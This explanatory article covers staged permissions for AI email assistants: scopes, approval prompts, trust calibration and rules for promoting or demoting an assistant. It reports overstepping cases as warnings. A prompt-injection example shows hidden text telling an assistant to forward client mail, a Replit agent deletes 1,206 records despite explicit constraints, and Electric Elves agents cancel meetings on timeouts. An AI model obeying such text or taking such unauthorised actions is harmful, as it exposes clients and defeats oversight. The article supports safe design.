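# Giving AI assistants permission to read, draft and send messages in stages

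## What reading, drafting and sending permissions allow

An AI email assistant uses a large language model to search old messages in a person's mailbox, summarise new ones, write replies and, if the owner permits, send them. Some assistants come with the mail service, and others are general chatbots that a user connects to an existing account. Granting permission in stages means giving the assistant these rights one at a time, usually reading first and sending last, if at all. This matters most in fields such as law, medicine, finance and customer service, where one wrong sentence in a reply can lose a client's case or harm a patient.

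### One message at four stages

Suppose a client of a small law firm writes to ask the deadline for responding to a lawsuit. In the lawyer's mailbox, a January letter gives the deadline as 28 March, but a February court order, attached to a message with an uninformative subject line, changed it to 14 March. An assistant that finds the letter but misses the order will give a wrong answer that looks normal.

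At the *read-only* stage, the assistant can search, read and summarise messages but cannot create, change or send any. It can gather the earlier correspondence and wrongly report that the response is due on 28 March, but the lawyer still writes and sends the answer. If she opens the order, she catches the error. If she copies the date from the summary, she passes the error on to the client herself. The mailbox needs no repair because the assistant has changed nothing in it. Reading is harder to undo, because disconnecting the assistant stops further reading but leaves the text it has already retrieved wherever its maker stored it. Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors*, a help page for the assistant Claude, says that the company keeps retrieved mail with the chat in which the user asked for it, so the user has to delete the chat to remove that copy.

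A *draft-only* assistant can also write a message and leave it for a person to edit and send. A reply naming 28 March is now in the drafts folder, addressed and signed. The lawyer checks the reply instead of writing it, which is quicker but easier to do badly. Until she sends it, she can correct or delete the draft without anyone outside the firm knowing it existed.

Under *send with approval*, the assistant can send each message only after a person approves it. The reply appears in an approval prompt, a request that stops the assistant until the user allows or refuses that one action. This can look almost the same on screen as a draft, since both show text and a button. However, a draft-only assistant has no means of sending, while an assistant at the approval stage can send but software holds it back until the user approves. The lawyer's task also narrows from editing the text to approving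 or refusing it.

After she answers yes, she can do very little to get the message back. Gmail lets a user cancel a message for at most 30 seconds after pressing send, and that delay may not cover messages sent by a connected program. Outlook's recall function generally works only on mailboxes inside the sender's organisation, and the client's mailbox is outside it.

With *unattended sending*, the assistant sends messages without a person approving each one. The client asks at eleven at night and reads "28 March" a minute later. The lawyer may or may not notice the reply in her sent folder the next morning. If she sends a correction well before 14 March, the harm may be slight, but the original stays in the client's inbox. Some systems add an automated check at this point, using software that screens a proposed action and blocks it, allows it or passes it to a person. To stop this reply,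 the check would have to take account of the February order, because the reply is polite, on topic and addressed to the right person.

### What makes a message high-stakes

Four features make a message high-stakes: the sender cannot recall it, it is sent in someone's name, it reaches people outside the organisation, and it may have legal, clinical or financial consequences. The reply about the deadline has all four. The client cannot tell that a program wrote it and will reasonably take it as her lawyer's advice.

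An unsent draft has at most the last of these features, and only potentially. Sending it adds the rest at once, so moving from drafting to sending is a bigger step than moving from reading to drafting. Mynavi News' *Google Workspace、AIエージェントの管理を強化 Gmail送信やファイル共有に事前承認* (2026), a Japanese report on new controls for outside AI agents, describes a Google policy that makes a similar distinction, under which agents can draft automatically but need the user's approval to email people outside the company.

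Almost any email to a client, even one confirming a lunch, goes outside the firm, is sent on its behalf and cannot be recalled. An email about a deadline differs from one about lunch in its consequences, which are the hardest feature for software to recognise. "Yes, that's fine" may accept a sandwich order or a settlement offer. An organisation can therefore write a workable rule about recipients fairly easily, but applying a rule about consequences requires a person or a program that can understand the message.

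### Connectors, tokens and scopes

A connector is software that links an assistant to a mailbox, calendar or file store. When the lawyer sets one up, her mail provider shows a consent screen listing the permissions the connector requests. If she agrees, the provider issues an access token, a string of characters that the connector presents with each request in place of her password. The token carries one or more scopes, named permissions that determine what the connector may do with the account. The provider checks every request against those scopes and refuses any they don't cover.

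An assistant's access can outlast its access token. According to Google's *Configure the Gmail MCP server*, a setup guide for developers, a token lasts an hour, but a connector with offline access can refresh it without a new sign-in. Access then continues until someone withdraws it. Withdrawal can also take time, and Google tells administrators that changes to what its own work agents can reach may take up to 24 hours, though they usually take effect sooner.

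In a company, the person who consents to a program's access may not be the person whose mailbox it uses. Microsoft requires consent from a user or an administrator before a program can use Graph, the interface to Microsoft 365 accounts. A delegated Graph permission lets the program act for a signed-in user, while an application permission lets it act with nobody signed in. The application form of the sending permission lets a program send as any user in the organisation. According to Microsoft's reference list of Graph permissions, an administrator must consent to that form, and administrators can limit the program to particular mailboxes.

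Whether an organisation can let an assistant draft messages but not send them depends on its email provider. Google describes the Gmail scope `gmail.compose` as "Manage drafts and send emails," and its list of Gmail scopes has none for drafts alone. Microsoft separates the two rights and says in its description of `Mail.ReadWrite` that the permission does not include sending.

| Right | Gmail scope | Microsoft Graph permission |
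|---|---|---|
| See headers but not the body | `gmail.metadata` | `Mail.ReadBasic` |
| Read messages | `gmail.readonly` | `Mail.Read` |
| Write drafts without being able to send | none | `Mail.ReadWrite` |
| Send only | `gmail.send` | `Mail.Send` |
| Write drafts and send | `gmail.compose` | `Mail.ReadWrite` with `Mail.Send` |

Microsoft's drafting permission, `Mail.ReadWrite`, also lets a program change and delete existing mail, which is more than a cautious firm would want. Microsoft's *Upcoming Breaking Changes to Modifying Sensitive Email Properties via Graph API* (2026) announces that from 31 December 2026, programs with this permission will be able to change the subject, body or recipients of drafts only. Changing them in other messages will require a higher permission and an administrator's consent. The announcement does not change programs' ability to delete mail.

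Google's labels for its scopes can mislead someone deciding which permissions to grant an assistant first. Google classes `gmail.send` as "sensitive" and `gmail.readonly` as "restricted", a stricter class that can require a security assessment. The classes are based on how much of the user's data a program can see. Anyone who used them to judge what a program can do to other people in the user's name would conclude that reading is riskier than sending.

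### Three places to enforce a limit

An organisation that wants a draft-only assistant can enforce the limit at the mail provider, in the assistant's settings, or through a written instruction to the assistant. A good way to compare these options is by what would have to go wrong for the assistant to send a message.

If the token lacks a sending scope, the provider refuses any request to send, even if the model is confused or the connector has a bug. The message could go out only if the provider's own check failed or someone granted a wider scope. However, scopes are coarse. A sending scope covers a message about lunch as well as one about a deadline, and neither provider lists a scope that allows sending to colleagues but not to clients.

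The assistant's settings allow finer control, since they can remove the sending tool from the model's available actions or hold each message for approval. Ordinary software enforces these settings, so the model cannot simply ignore them. But the token may still permit sending, in which case a changed setting or a fault in that software is enough to release a message. The Claude connector for Gmail works this way. Anthropic notes that Google's consent screen mentions sending, and it relies on approval prompts inside Claude to control it. In the mode that runs without asking each time, an automated check partly replaces those prompts, and Anthropic warns that it "can miss risky actions".

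An assistant may be limited to drafting only because it has no sending tool, even though its permission covers sending. Google's Gmail server had this limit. It follows the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking AI systems to outside tools. In August 2026, Google's *Configure the Gmail MCP server* listed nine tools for searching, reading, labelling and drafting email, but none for sending it. Developers following the guide still had to request `gmail.compose`, which covers sending as well as drafting. By late November, the list included tools to send, reply and forward.

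Those tools came with an approval step that Google runs on the server before an agent sends mail or takes certain other sensitive actions. A user's approval cannot override an administrator's block. The step has some of the strength of a scope, because the provider applies it, and the precision of a setting, because it covers each message. But it protects only requests that pass through that server. Google's older programming interface requires only a valid token. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Requires AI Agents to Access Workspace Through Approved Methods* quotes Google as saying it designed that interface "for human-paced apps where a valid OAuth token implied user intent". (OAuth is the standard that governs these tokens.) Google plans to block AI agents' access to that interface from 1 February 2027, according to Help Net Security's *Google mandates MCP or CLI access for Workspace AI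 agents*.

A written instruction, such as "never send anything without asking me", is the weakest of the three. The model considers it along with all the other text in its context and will usually follow it. But if the model misreads the instruction or loses track of it during a long task, and it has a working sending tool and a token that permits sending, nothing else stops the message.

Instructions are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an assistant wrongly treats text in a message or document as an instruction. For example, a stranger might send the firm an enquiry that ends with a request, in white type on a white background, to forward the latest client correspondence to another address. A language model receives both its owner's instructions and the mail as text, and it has no fully reliable way to tell them apart. Google's setup guide sensibly advises users to avoid having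 an assistant process email from unverified sources, but this is very hard to do in a mailbox meant for enquiries from strangers. Injected text may lead an assistant to break a written rule, but the assistant still can't take an action if it lacks the required scope.

If a firm uses Microsoft 365, Microsoft can enforce a draft-only limit. A firm on Gmail has to rely on the assistant's settings or Google's approval step. Alternatively, it can grant only `gmail.readonly`, have the assistant write its reply in the chat window, and let the lawyer paste the text into a message herself. This is clumsy, but it gives the assistant no permission to send through Gmail.

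### Trust, reliance and calibration

All of these limits only put a person between the assistant and the client, so how much they protect the client depends on what that person does. Automation researchers had terms for describing this before language models existed. The standard reference is *Trust in Automation*, a 2004 review by John Lee and Katrina See.

Lee and See treat trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person could lose something. Reliance is behaviour. In the law firm, trust is what the lawyer would report if asked about the assistant, while her reliance shows in whether she sends its draft unedited. Trust influences reliance, but so do workload, time pressure and confidence in one's own skill. A lawyer may say that she does not trust the assistant with dates and still send the 28 March draft at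 the end of a long day. Surveys of trust and records of use can therefore differ even when both are accurate.

Trust calibration is the match between how far a person trusts a system and how reliable it is at the task in hand. Lee and See explain that people who trust a system beyond its capability use it where they should not, while people who trust it too little neglect help that they could safely use. They add that a person should be able to trust one function more than another, and to revise that trust when the system changes. An assistant that summarises long threads well may still be poor at working out which of two documents governs a deadline, so the lawyer can infer little about how it handles dates from its good summaries. After the assistant's maker replaces the underlying model, even her experience with summaries is partly out of date.

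Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated suggestions without checking them enough. It can lead a person to act on a wrong suggestion, as when the lawyer approves the reply with the wrong date. It can also lead a person to overlook something the system omits, as when the lawyer doesn't search for a court order because the assistant never mentioned one. An approval prompt offers some protection against the first error because the lawyer can see the date and question it. It offers much less against the second because a prompt that shows only the finished reply contains no trace of the court order the assistant missed.

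## The argument for granting permissions in stages

A lawyer who has just connected an assistant to her mailbox does not know how often it will get a date wrong. If it can only draft, she finds out by correcting its mistakes rather than by hearing about them from a client. The argument for staging is that she should learn how good the assistant is while its mistakes do little harm, and let it send only if what she has learned justifies the risk. The idea comes from research in the 1990s on software that had to choose, one action at a time, whether to act for its user or ask first.

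### Thresholds for suggesting and for acting

Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT, designed some of the first assistants that learned by watching their users. In *Agents that Reduce Work and Information Overload* (1994), she described one for email. When a message arrived, the assistant compared it with messages the user had already dealt with, predicted what she would do with it, and gave the prediction a confidence score. The user set two thresholds. If the score was above the higher "do-it" threshold, the assistant carried out the action and listed it for her to inspect later. If the score was between that and the lower "tell-me" threshold, the assistant only suggested the action. With thresholds of 0.9 and 0.5, for example, it would file a newsletter by itself at a confidence of 0.95 and suggest filing it at 0.7.

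Maes wrote that such an agent "acquires its competence by learning from the user", in a passage that Elon University reproduces. A new assistant has few examples, so it mostly makes suggestions, and it acts alone more often as the examples build up. This is close to staging, except that the assistant gets more freedom based on its own confidence score.

Maes left users to pick the thresholds, but Eric Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, showed how to calculate them from how bad each kind of mistake would be. His example in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) was LookOut, an Outlook add-on that read each message the user opened and estimated the probability that she wanted to schedule something. It could then fill in an appointment, ask whether she wanted one, or do nothing.

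Horvitz chooses the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is. Let *p* be the probability that the user has the goal in question. Let u(A,G) be the value, on a scale from zero to one, of acting (A) when she has that goal (G), and let ¬ mean "not". Then:

- Expected utility of acting = *p* × u(A,G) + (1 − *p*) × u(A,¬G)
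- Expected utility of not acting = *p* × u(¬A,G) + (1 − *p*) × u(¬A,¬G)

The threshold, *p\**, is the probability at which these are equal. Write B for u(A,G) − u(¬A,G), the gain from acting when she wants the action, and C for u(¬A,¬G) − u(A,¬G), the loss from acting when she does not. Setting the two expected utilities equal gives *p* × B = (1 − *p*) × C, and therefore:

*p\** = C / (B + C)

If an unwanted action does nine times as much harm as a wanted one does good, the system should act only when it is more than 90% sure that the action is wanted.

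Horvitz then adds asking as a third option, with two utilities of its own. Here is how that might look for a reply to a client, with invented values:

| Option | She wants this reply sent | She does not want it sent |
|---|---|---|
| Send | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Ask first | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Do nothing | 0.80 | 1.00 |

If the assistant could only send or do nothing, it should send when it is more than 83% confident, since B is 0.2 and C is 1. If it can also ask, it should ask when its confidence is between 10% and 98%, and send without asking only above 98%. An easy way to ask therefore raises the confidence an assistant needs before it should act alone. If its questions become a nuisance and the value of asking drops to 0.90 in both columns, it should ask only between 50% and 90%.

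All of this depends on *p* being accurate. A system whose 99% confidence estimates are right only 90% of the time will act far too often. LookOut could tolerate some overconfidence because even its most autonomous action ended with an appointment that the user could edit before saving, much like a draft email.

### Four costly mistakes in an office

*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes Electric Elves, a system that gave assistants more authority than that. The researchers built it for their own group at the University of Southern California. Each user had an agent called Friday that could reschedule meetings, volunteer its user for presentations and order lunch.

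The first version of Friday learned two sets of rules from its user's answers, one for choosing an action and one for deciding whether to ask first. Early tests were promising, but when Friday asked a question and got no answer, it waited indefinitely while colleagues sat in a meeting room. The group then changed Friday to make the decision itself after five minutes without an answer.

When the group ran this version around the clock, one agent cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had overgeneralised from its training examples. Another cancelled the weekly research meeting when the time limit expired. A third delayed a single meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time. Tambe's agent volunteered him for a presentation he did not want to give, also after a time limit expired.

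The time limit is the most useful part of this story for anyone designing an approval prompt. Friday asked because it was badly placed to decide, and five minutes without a reply did not change that. An email assistant that sends a message when its approval prompt expires would have the same flaw.

The redesigned agents used a Markov decision process, a method for planning a sequence of actions whose results are uncertain, to weigh the quality of a decision against the harm of waiting for it. Friday could now ask its user, postpone the meeting once to allow more time for an answer, ask again, and act alone only if that still looked better than waiting. For a small meeting whose active participant was in her office, acting at once had a value of 14.8 in the group's model, asking and waiting without limit −277, and asking before acting 41.9. For a passive participant in a large meeting who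 was away from the department, asking first had no higher value than acting at once. These values are the model's estimates, not measurements from the office.

An email assistant can do the rough equivalent of postponing a meeting by sending a short acknowledgement that promises an answer by noon tomorrow. This gives the lawyer time to check the deadline. The assistant is still making a promise in her name, but it is one she can easily keep.

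Users also wanted limits that did not depend on Friday's calculations. The group let them forbid particular actions, such as moving a meeting to lunchtime or acting without asking in the five minutes before a meeting. A permission stage sets the same kind of limit, because a draft-only assistant cannot send a message however confident it is that it should.

Scerri and colleagues report that none of the four mistakes recurred after the redesign. Ten people used the new version heavily between June and December 2000, and for most of them the agents made at least half of the meeting delays without asking. This evidence is encouraging but weak, because the users included the system's own designers, there was no comparison group, and so much changed at once that nobody can tell which change helped. As a side effect, some users arrived early in case their agent decided they were late. The project's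 retrospective, *Electric Elves* (2008) by Tambe, Bowring and colleagues, includes privacy and social norms among its lessons.

### When reviewing a message pays for itself

Whether to keep a person in the loop is partly a matter of arithmetic. Suppose that reviewing a message costs *r* and a bad message costs L. The assistant gets a share *p* of its messages wrong, and the reviewer catches a share *c* of those errors. Without review, the expected loss on each message is *p* × L. With review, it is *r* + *p* × (1 − *c*) × L. Review is cheaper when:

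*p* × *c* × L > *r*

With *r* at $0.50 and L at $500, a reviewer who catches everything pays for herself once the assistant errs more than once in 1,000 messages. One who catches half the errors does so above one in 500. The cost of a bad message changes these figures enormously:

| Cost of a bad message | Break-even error rate, perfect reviewer | Break-even error rate, reviewer who catches half |
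|---|---|---|
| $2 | 25% | 50% |
| $500 | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| $50,000 | 0.001% | 0.002% |

If 1% of messages contain an error and each error costs $500, unattended sending loses an average of $5.00 per message. A reviewer who catches half the errors reduces the total to $3.00, of which $2.50 comes from the errors she misses. Review can therefore be worth paying for even when the assistant is too unreliable to use. To decide whether to use the assistant at all, the firm has to compare the $3.00 with what it costs the lawyer to write the message herself, including the cost of her own mistakes.

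The sum also treats *r* and *c* as separate, although careful reading takes time. For a lawyer who charges $300 an hour, $0.50 covers six seconds, which is enough to notice a reply addressed to the wrong client but not to open the February court order. If checking the order takes three minutes, it costs $15. When a mistake costs $500, that check is worth the money only if the assistant gets more than 3% of deadlines wrong. When a mistake costs $50,000, the threshold falls to 0.03%. A sensible firm would spend three minutes checking a message about a deadline, and six seconds or none on a message about lunch.

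### What a level of autonomy measures

Researchers have proposed several scales for how much freedom a machine should have, and they do not all measure the same thing. In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divide a machine's work into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each of these to a different degree, from offering no help to acting without telling anyone. At a level between these, the machine acts unless a person objects in time, which is close to the arrangement that failed in the Elves' office. The paper evaluates a design first by its effects on the person, including workload and complacency, and only then by the machine's reliability and how much harm its errors cause.

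Their division explains why reading, drafting and sending are separate permissions. An assistant can search a mailbox entirely by itself, suggest a reply, and have no part in sending it. Permission to send gives the assistant a new kind of work, not just a little more freedom in the work it already does.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the user's role. As the agent's autonomy increases, the user goes from an operator who directs the work to a collaborator who shares it, a consultant who gives advice, an approver, and finally an observer who can only switch the agent off. They treat autonomy as the designer's choice, so a very capable agent may still have to ask before every step. They also separate autonomy from what an agent's tools allow it to do. By their definitions, a read-only assistant that summarises mail all night without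 supervision has a lot of autonomy but few powers.

The paper's "approver" level differs from "send with approval", despite the similar names. An agent at the approver level stops only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential, and handles everything else alone. An assistant that needs approval for every message gives its user far more control, so it belongs nearer the "operator" level.

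*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a third scheme, from ExxonMobil, that gives each system two ratings. One, from C1 to C5, covers what the system can do, and the other, from A1 to A5, covers what the company allows it to do. Capability limits permission, and the company chooses a level within that limit based on the possible damage, whether anyone can undo it and who will answer for it. At A2 the system only advises, while at A3 it can act, but only with a safeguard such as a person's approval or a way to reverse the action.

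None of these schemes was designed around email, so their matches with the four mailbox stages are approximate:

| Mailbox stage | Parasuraman and colleagues | Feng and colleagues | Zheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Gathers and analyses information | Depends on how closely the user directs it | A1 or A2 |
| Draft-only | Suggests an action | Operator or collaborator | A2 |
| Send with approval | Acts after approval | Operator, if it asks about every message | A3 |
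| Unattended sending | Acts without approval | Approver or observer | A4 or A5 |

The ExxonMobil scheme fits the argument for staging best, because it doesn't let an organisation grant more rights just because the model is better. Zheng and colleagues describe a system for repairing gaps in drilling data that they rate C4 but hold at A3, since an unsupervised repair job could corrupt other data. The company could start the system at A2, raise it as confidence grows and mistakes become easier to undo, and lower it again if conditions change. They give no error rates from before and after the scheme, so their examples show how a company might apply it but don't establish that it reduces harm.

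### Five premises and the objections to them

The argument for granting permissions in stages depends on five assumptions, any of which could be false. It assumes that possible harm rises with each stage and that performance at one stage predicts performance at the next. It also assumes that reviewers notice errors, that owners can withdraw permissions in time, and that the benefits of staging justify the delay.

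The claim that more authority allows more harm looks like the safest part of the argument. In a 2025 talk, David Woods, who studies how complex systems fail, warned that misbehaving software does more damage as people delegate more authority to more capable systems. An assistant that can send messages can normally read them too, so every accident possible at the reading stage remains possible later, and sending adds new ones. That justifies granting permission to read first, even at a law firm, where a leaked case file might do more damage than any wrong reply. But a firm that worries most about confidentiality should do its most careful checking before it lets the assistant read anything.

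The idea that good work at one stage predicts good work at the next is much harder to defend. Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, retells a Fortune story about an entrepreneur who used Replit's coding agent and wrote his key constraints in capital letters. The agent performed well enough for eight days, then deleted 1,206 executives' records on the ninth. This is a single anecdote from another kind of work, but we would learn just as little about rare failures from a good week of email.

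Averages can hide the same problem. Suppose an assistant handles 100 messages. An error would cost $2 in 99 of them and $50,000 in the other, which concerns a court deadline. The assistant has a 1% chance of getting each easy message wrong and a 10% chance of getting the deadline wrong. The expected loss is about $50 a message. Multiplying the overall error rate (about 1.1%) by the cost of an error in a message picked at random (about $500) gives only about $5.50, because it ignores the fact that the assistant is most likely to get the most expensive message wrong. A firm should therefore judge the assistant's record on deadlines separately.

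Sending also requires judging whether a message should go out at all, which drafting may never test. LookOut's manual mode suggests a partial test, since it could show a red check mark whenever LookOut would have acted by itself. A drafting assistant could likewise record which drafts it would have sent, and the lawyer could compare that list with what she sent. This would test the assistant's judgement on ordinary mail without exposing a client to its mistakes, but it would not show how the assistant will handle a trick that no attacker has tried yet.

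One objection to the premise about reviewers is that people approve things without reading them. Feng and colleagues list this "rubber stamping" as an unsolved problem for agents that ask for approval. But even a poor reviewer can save more than she costs. If a review costs $0.50 and a mistake costs $500, a reviewer who catches only one error in ten saves the firm money when the assistant errs more than 1% of the time. A reviewer who catches nothing only adds cost, and she may also make the firm feel safer than it is.

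Feng and colleagues point out that a reviewer may introduce errors when the material is too complex for her to follow. If she spoils one good message in 1,000, that adds about $0.50 to the cost of each review and doubles the break-even error rate. In correspondence, though, a reviewer often knows things the assistant cannot, such as what the client said on the phone yesterday, and the case for review is strongest when she does.

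Demoting an assistant, which means moving it back to a stage with fewer rights, does nothing about messages it has already sent. Suppose an unattended assistant sends 40 messages a day and gets 1% of them wrong, at a cost of $500 each, and nobody notices for five days. By then it will have sent about two bad messages, costing about $1,000. The owner can reduce that loss by capping its daily messages and reading a sample of them every evening. These measures are adequate for $500 mistakes but help little when the first bad message could lose a case.

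The remaining objection is that staging wastes time on mail that hardly matters. If a wrong message costs $2 and each review costs $0.50, even a perfect reviewer is not worth paying for until the assistant gets a quarter of its messages wrong. Review also delays replies, which is a problem for a patient waiting to hear whether her appointment has moved. An organisation could reasonably let an assistant send appointment reminders from the first day, without drafting them for approval, if it uses fixed wording and a list of known recipients. Feng and colleagues similarly recommend the approver level for work with many low-stakes decisions.

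This is a good argument for skipping stages for particular types of message, provided that software can recognise the type, which is easy with a fixed template but hard with free text. It is a weak argument for giving an assistant unrestricted permission over a whole mailbox just because most of the mail is trivial.

For other work, it may be best never to let the assistant go beyond drafting. Zheng and colleagues describe an assistant for oilfield engineers, who have about 20,000 written reports to review each year. They judge it capable of acting under supervision, but the company lets it only advise, because nobody can check its conclusions independently and engineers cannot undo a wrong choice of equipment once it is down the well. Feng and colleagues also favour their lowest level of autonomy for high-stakes work that requires expertise.

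For email, the case is even stronger because moving from draft-only to send with approval gains little. The lawyer has to read the reply either way, and she only avoids having to press send. She also gives up editing, and the assistant gains the ability to send. Send with approval makes most sense as a step towards unattended sending, or for a long task in which email is one of many actions. A firm that has ruled out unattended sending for client advice has little reason to move beyond draft-only.

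The best reply is that keeping the assistant at the drafting stage permanently may protect clients less than it appears to. A lawyer who has sent 200 good drafts unedited may stop reading them, and the assistant is then effectively sending messages unattended. But moving it to a stage with more rights would not make her read more carefully, and would remove her last chance to catch an error. If missing a deadline would cost $50,000, even a reviewer who catches half the errors is worth keeping until the assistant's error rate falls below one in 50,000, and no small firm will send enough replies about such deadlines to prove that it has.

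## Proposed rules for raising and lowering an assistant's permissions

A firm that starts its assistant at the drafting stage has to decide what would justify letting it send messages, or taking that permission away. Researchers proposed several rules for this in 2026. They mostly agree that software may demote an assistant without waiting for a person, but disagree on whether software may also promote one and on what evidence a promotion needs. None tested a promotion rule on real email.

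### A promotion rule based on corrections

Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, give the most explicit rule. They rate an assistant separately on each skill, such as confirming appointments, and place each skill in one of four states:

| State | What the assistant may do | Closest mailbox stage |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-L0, "Observe-only" | Watch people work, without producing anything | Read-only, but without summaries |
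| L0, "Sandbox" | Write isolated drafts, all of which a person reviews | Draft-only |
| L1, "Draft" | Prepare output that takes effect once a person approves it | Send with approval |
| L2, "Autonomous" | Act alone under continuous monitoring | Unattended sending |

A person can move a skill out of Pre-L0 after a set number of observed sessions. Every later promotion depends on the correction rate, ρ, which is the share of outputs that a person had to correct. The system calculates it over separate windows of N consecutive outputs. A skill moves up only if it meets all of these conditions:

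- The correction rate in the current window is lower than it was three windows earlier: ρ(W<sub>t</sub>) < ρ(W<sub>t−3</sub>).
- The current rate is at or below a fixed limit: ρ(W<sub>t</sub>) ≤ τ.
- If the firm has a validated automatic scorer, a required share of the window's outputs reach an acceptable score.
- A person records an explicit authorisation.

Suppose the lawyer corrects 9, 6, 4 and then 2 drafts in successive windows of 50. The correction rate has fallen from 18% to 4%. If the limit is 5% and there is no scorer, the skill is eligible to move up, and it does so if she signs off.

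The system demotes a skill, without needing a signature, when the skill's correction rate passes a separate limit or when incoming requests look too unfamiliar. To regain the higher state, the skill must pass the whole test again and get a new authorisation.

An assistant that needs no corrections from the start can never meet the requirement to improve, because its correction rate can't fall below zero. If the windows hold 50 drafts, an assistant whose underlying correction rate stays at 10% will meet the requirement by luck about 43% of the time. The fixed limit is more useful, but it counts a changed comma the same as a changed court date. A law firm would do better to drop the requirement to improve and count only corrections that would have mattered to the client.

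Weber and Taneja acknowledge that a low correction rate may mean the reviewer has stopped checking. They recommend seeded checks, in which someone plants known errors to see whether the reviewer notices them. After promotion to L2, people step in only for exceptions, so the correction rate can also fall simply because nobody is reading the messages.

The experiment tested the system's quality measurements but not the promotion rule, and no skill moved up or down a state. One language model answered 40 to 60 prompts in each condition, and another graded the answers. The average score rose from 0.717 to 0.957 after the system received structured material on an expert's methods. It fell to 0.930 when the requests moved to a new topic, and recovered when the system changed how it composed answers. The results include no confidence intervals or human grades.

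### Who may raise a level

*The Agentic Company OS* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) proposes four permission levels for business agents. At *shadow*, the agent drafts actions but never carries them out. At *assist*, a person approves each drafted action before the agent carries it out. At *autonomous-sampled*, the agent acts alone and a person spot-checks a fraction of its actions. At *full*, the agent acts freely and the firm audits it afterwards.

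Under the paper's proposal, only a person can raise an agent's permission level. A simple program with fixed rules may lower it after a severe drop in performance, but the language model cannot change it. Code outside the model checks the level when the agent tries to act. The paper doesn't specify how good or bad results should otherwise change the level, so a firm would still need its own test for promotion. It is a position paper with no experiment.

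The sampled level is a useful addition to the mailbox stages, but it protects the firm more than its clients. If the lawyer reads one in 20 sent messages and recognises every error, she will find, on average, one of every 20 bad messages. That may be enough for her to decide to demote the assistant, but clients will already have received the bad messages.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) distinguishes an agent's reputation, which is its public record, from trust, which depends on who is delegating and what the task is. An agent with a weak record would face spending caps and mandatory oversight, while one with a strong record would work with little intervention. An agent may hold standing permission for routine work that someone can undo. For high-stakes work, it would get access only for the task at hand, with a person's approval where appropriate. If its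 reputation suddenly dropped, software would cancel its access tokens. This is a conceptual framework from Google DeepMind, not a tested system, but it supports treating sending as a separate step because it lists sending an external email as irreversible and drafting one as reversible.

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) lets software raise an agent's authority as well as lower it, but only up to a ceiling that a person or organisation sets. Below that ceiling, the system works out how much authority the current evidence supports. It checks whether the evidence is valid and whether it applies to the present situation. For example, a record of 500 good drafts about employment disputes remains valid when a law firm takes its first patent case, but it may not apply to patents. A promotion policy can also require a minimum observation period,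 stress tests or human approval. Shajari suggests making demotion faster than promotion, with waiting periods to keep an agent from switching repeatedly between levels.

Shajari ran 48 scenario tests on a simulated trading system. In one, when the market moved outside the conditions of earlier evaluations, the software cut the largest permitted order from $10,000 to $1,000 and withdrew live trading. It restored the earlier authority when the market returned to normal. In another, it rejected an order that it had authorised before authority was reduced. The software followed its rules in these tests, but they did not cover gradual promotion from a low starting level.

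The rejected order has a direct equivalent in email. Suppose the lawyer approves a reply at 6 p.m. and schedules it for 9 a.m. the next day. If the firm demotes the assistant overnight, the software should ask for her approval again before sending the reply.

A small firm is better off requiring a person to approve every promotion. Promotions are rare, so waiting a day for one does little harm. Demotion is more urgent because an unattended assistant can send many bad messages before anyone reads an alert.

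### One mailbox, several stages

A single permission stage for the whole mailbox is easy to understand, but it lets an assistant earn permission to send difficult messages by handling easy ones well. Tomašev and colleagues warn that an agent can inflate its reputation by accepting only simple tasks. An email assistant's reputation can be inflated even if it doesn't choose its tasks, because most of the ones it receives are simple.

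Larsen and Moghaddam avoid this by attaching trust to skills. In their example, one sales agent can qualify leads at the full level while it negotiates contracts only at the shadow level. Legal commitments and large refunds stay behind an approval gate whatever the agent's record elsewhere. In the lawyer's mailbox, the same approach might look like this:

| Message | First stage | Highest stage | What could justify promotion |
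|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment confirmation with fixed wording, to a known client | Send with approval | Unattended sending | A clean record on confirmations |
| Reply about a court deadline | Draft-only | Draft-only | Nothing |
| Settlement offer | Draft-only | Draft-only | Nothing |

The bottom two rows are ceilings the firm chooses, like the permission ratings Zheng and colleagues describe at ExxonMobil. Few lawyers would accept responsibility for a settlement offer they had not read. An offer also needs the client's agreement, however accurate the assistant's past drafts have been.

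Larsen and Moghaddam's design grants permission by skill, so it checks which skill the agent is using but not what the message contains. An assistant with permission to confirm appointments could write, "See you on Tuesday at ten, and we accept the $40,000." The firm can prevent this by using a template in which the assistant fills in only the date, time and place.

Limits on recipients help too, but they cannot replace limits on message type. A list of known clients would stop the assistant from sending a confirmation to a stranger, but it would not distinguish a harmless confirmation from advice about a deadline sent to the same client. The firm should assign a permission stage to each message type and use the recipient list as an extra restriction. It must enforce both in the assistant's settings or other software, because scopes are too coarse to enforce either.

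Demotion can also apply to a single type of message. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026) proposes lowering the level of an agent that repairs computer networks only for the category of incident in which it fails too often. If the assistant puts the wrong time in a confirmation, the firm could suspend only confirmations. But if it sends one client's letter to another, the fault may lie in how it picks recipients, so the firm should stop it from sending anything.

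### How many clean drafts a promotion needs

The proposals give little guidance on where to set their limits. Weber and Taneja give no values for the window size or correction limits. *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* (2026) reports simulations of restricting and restoring authority, but its weights and thresholds are design choices not calibrated against real performance. A firm can use basic statistics to set better limits.

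Suppose an assistant gets a share *p* of its drafts wrong, each error is independent of the others, and the reviewer notices them all. The chance of seeing no errors in *n* drafts is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%. For a clean record it is roughly 3/*n*:

- 50 clean drafts support a bound of about 6%.
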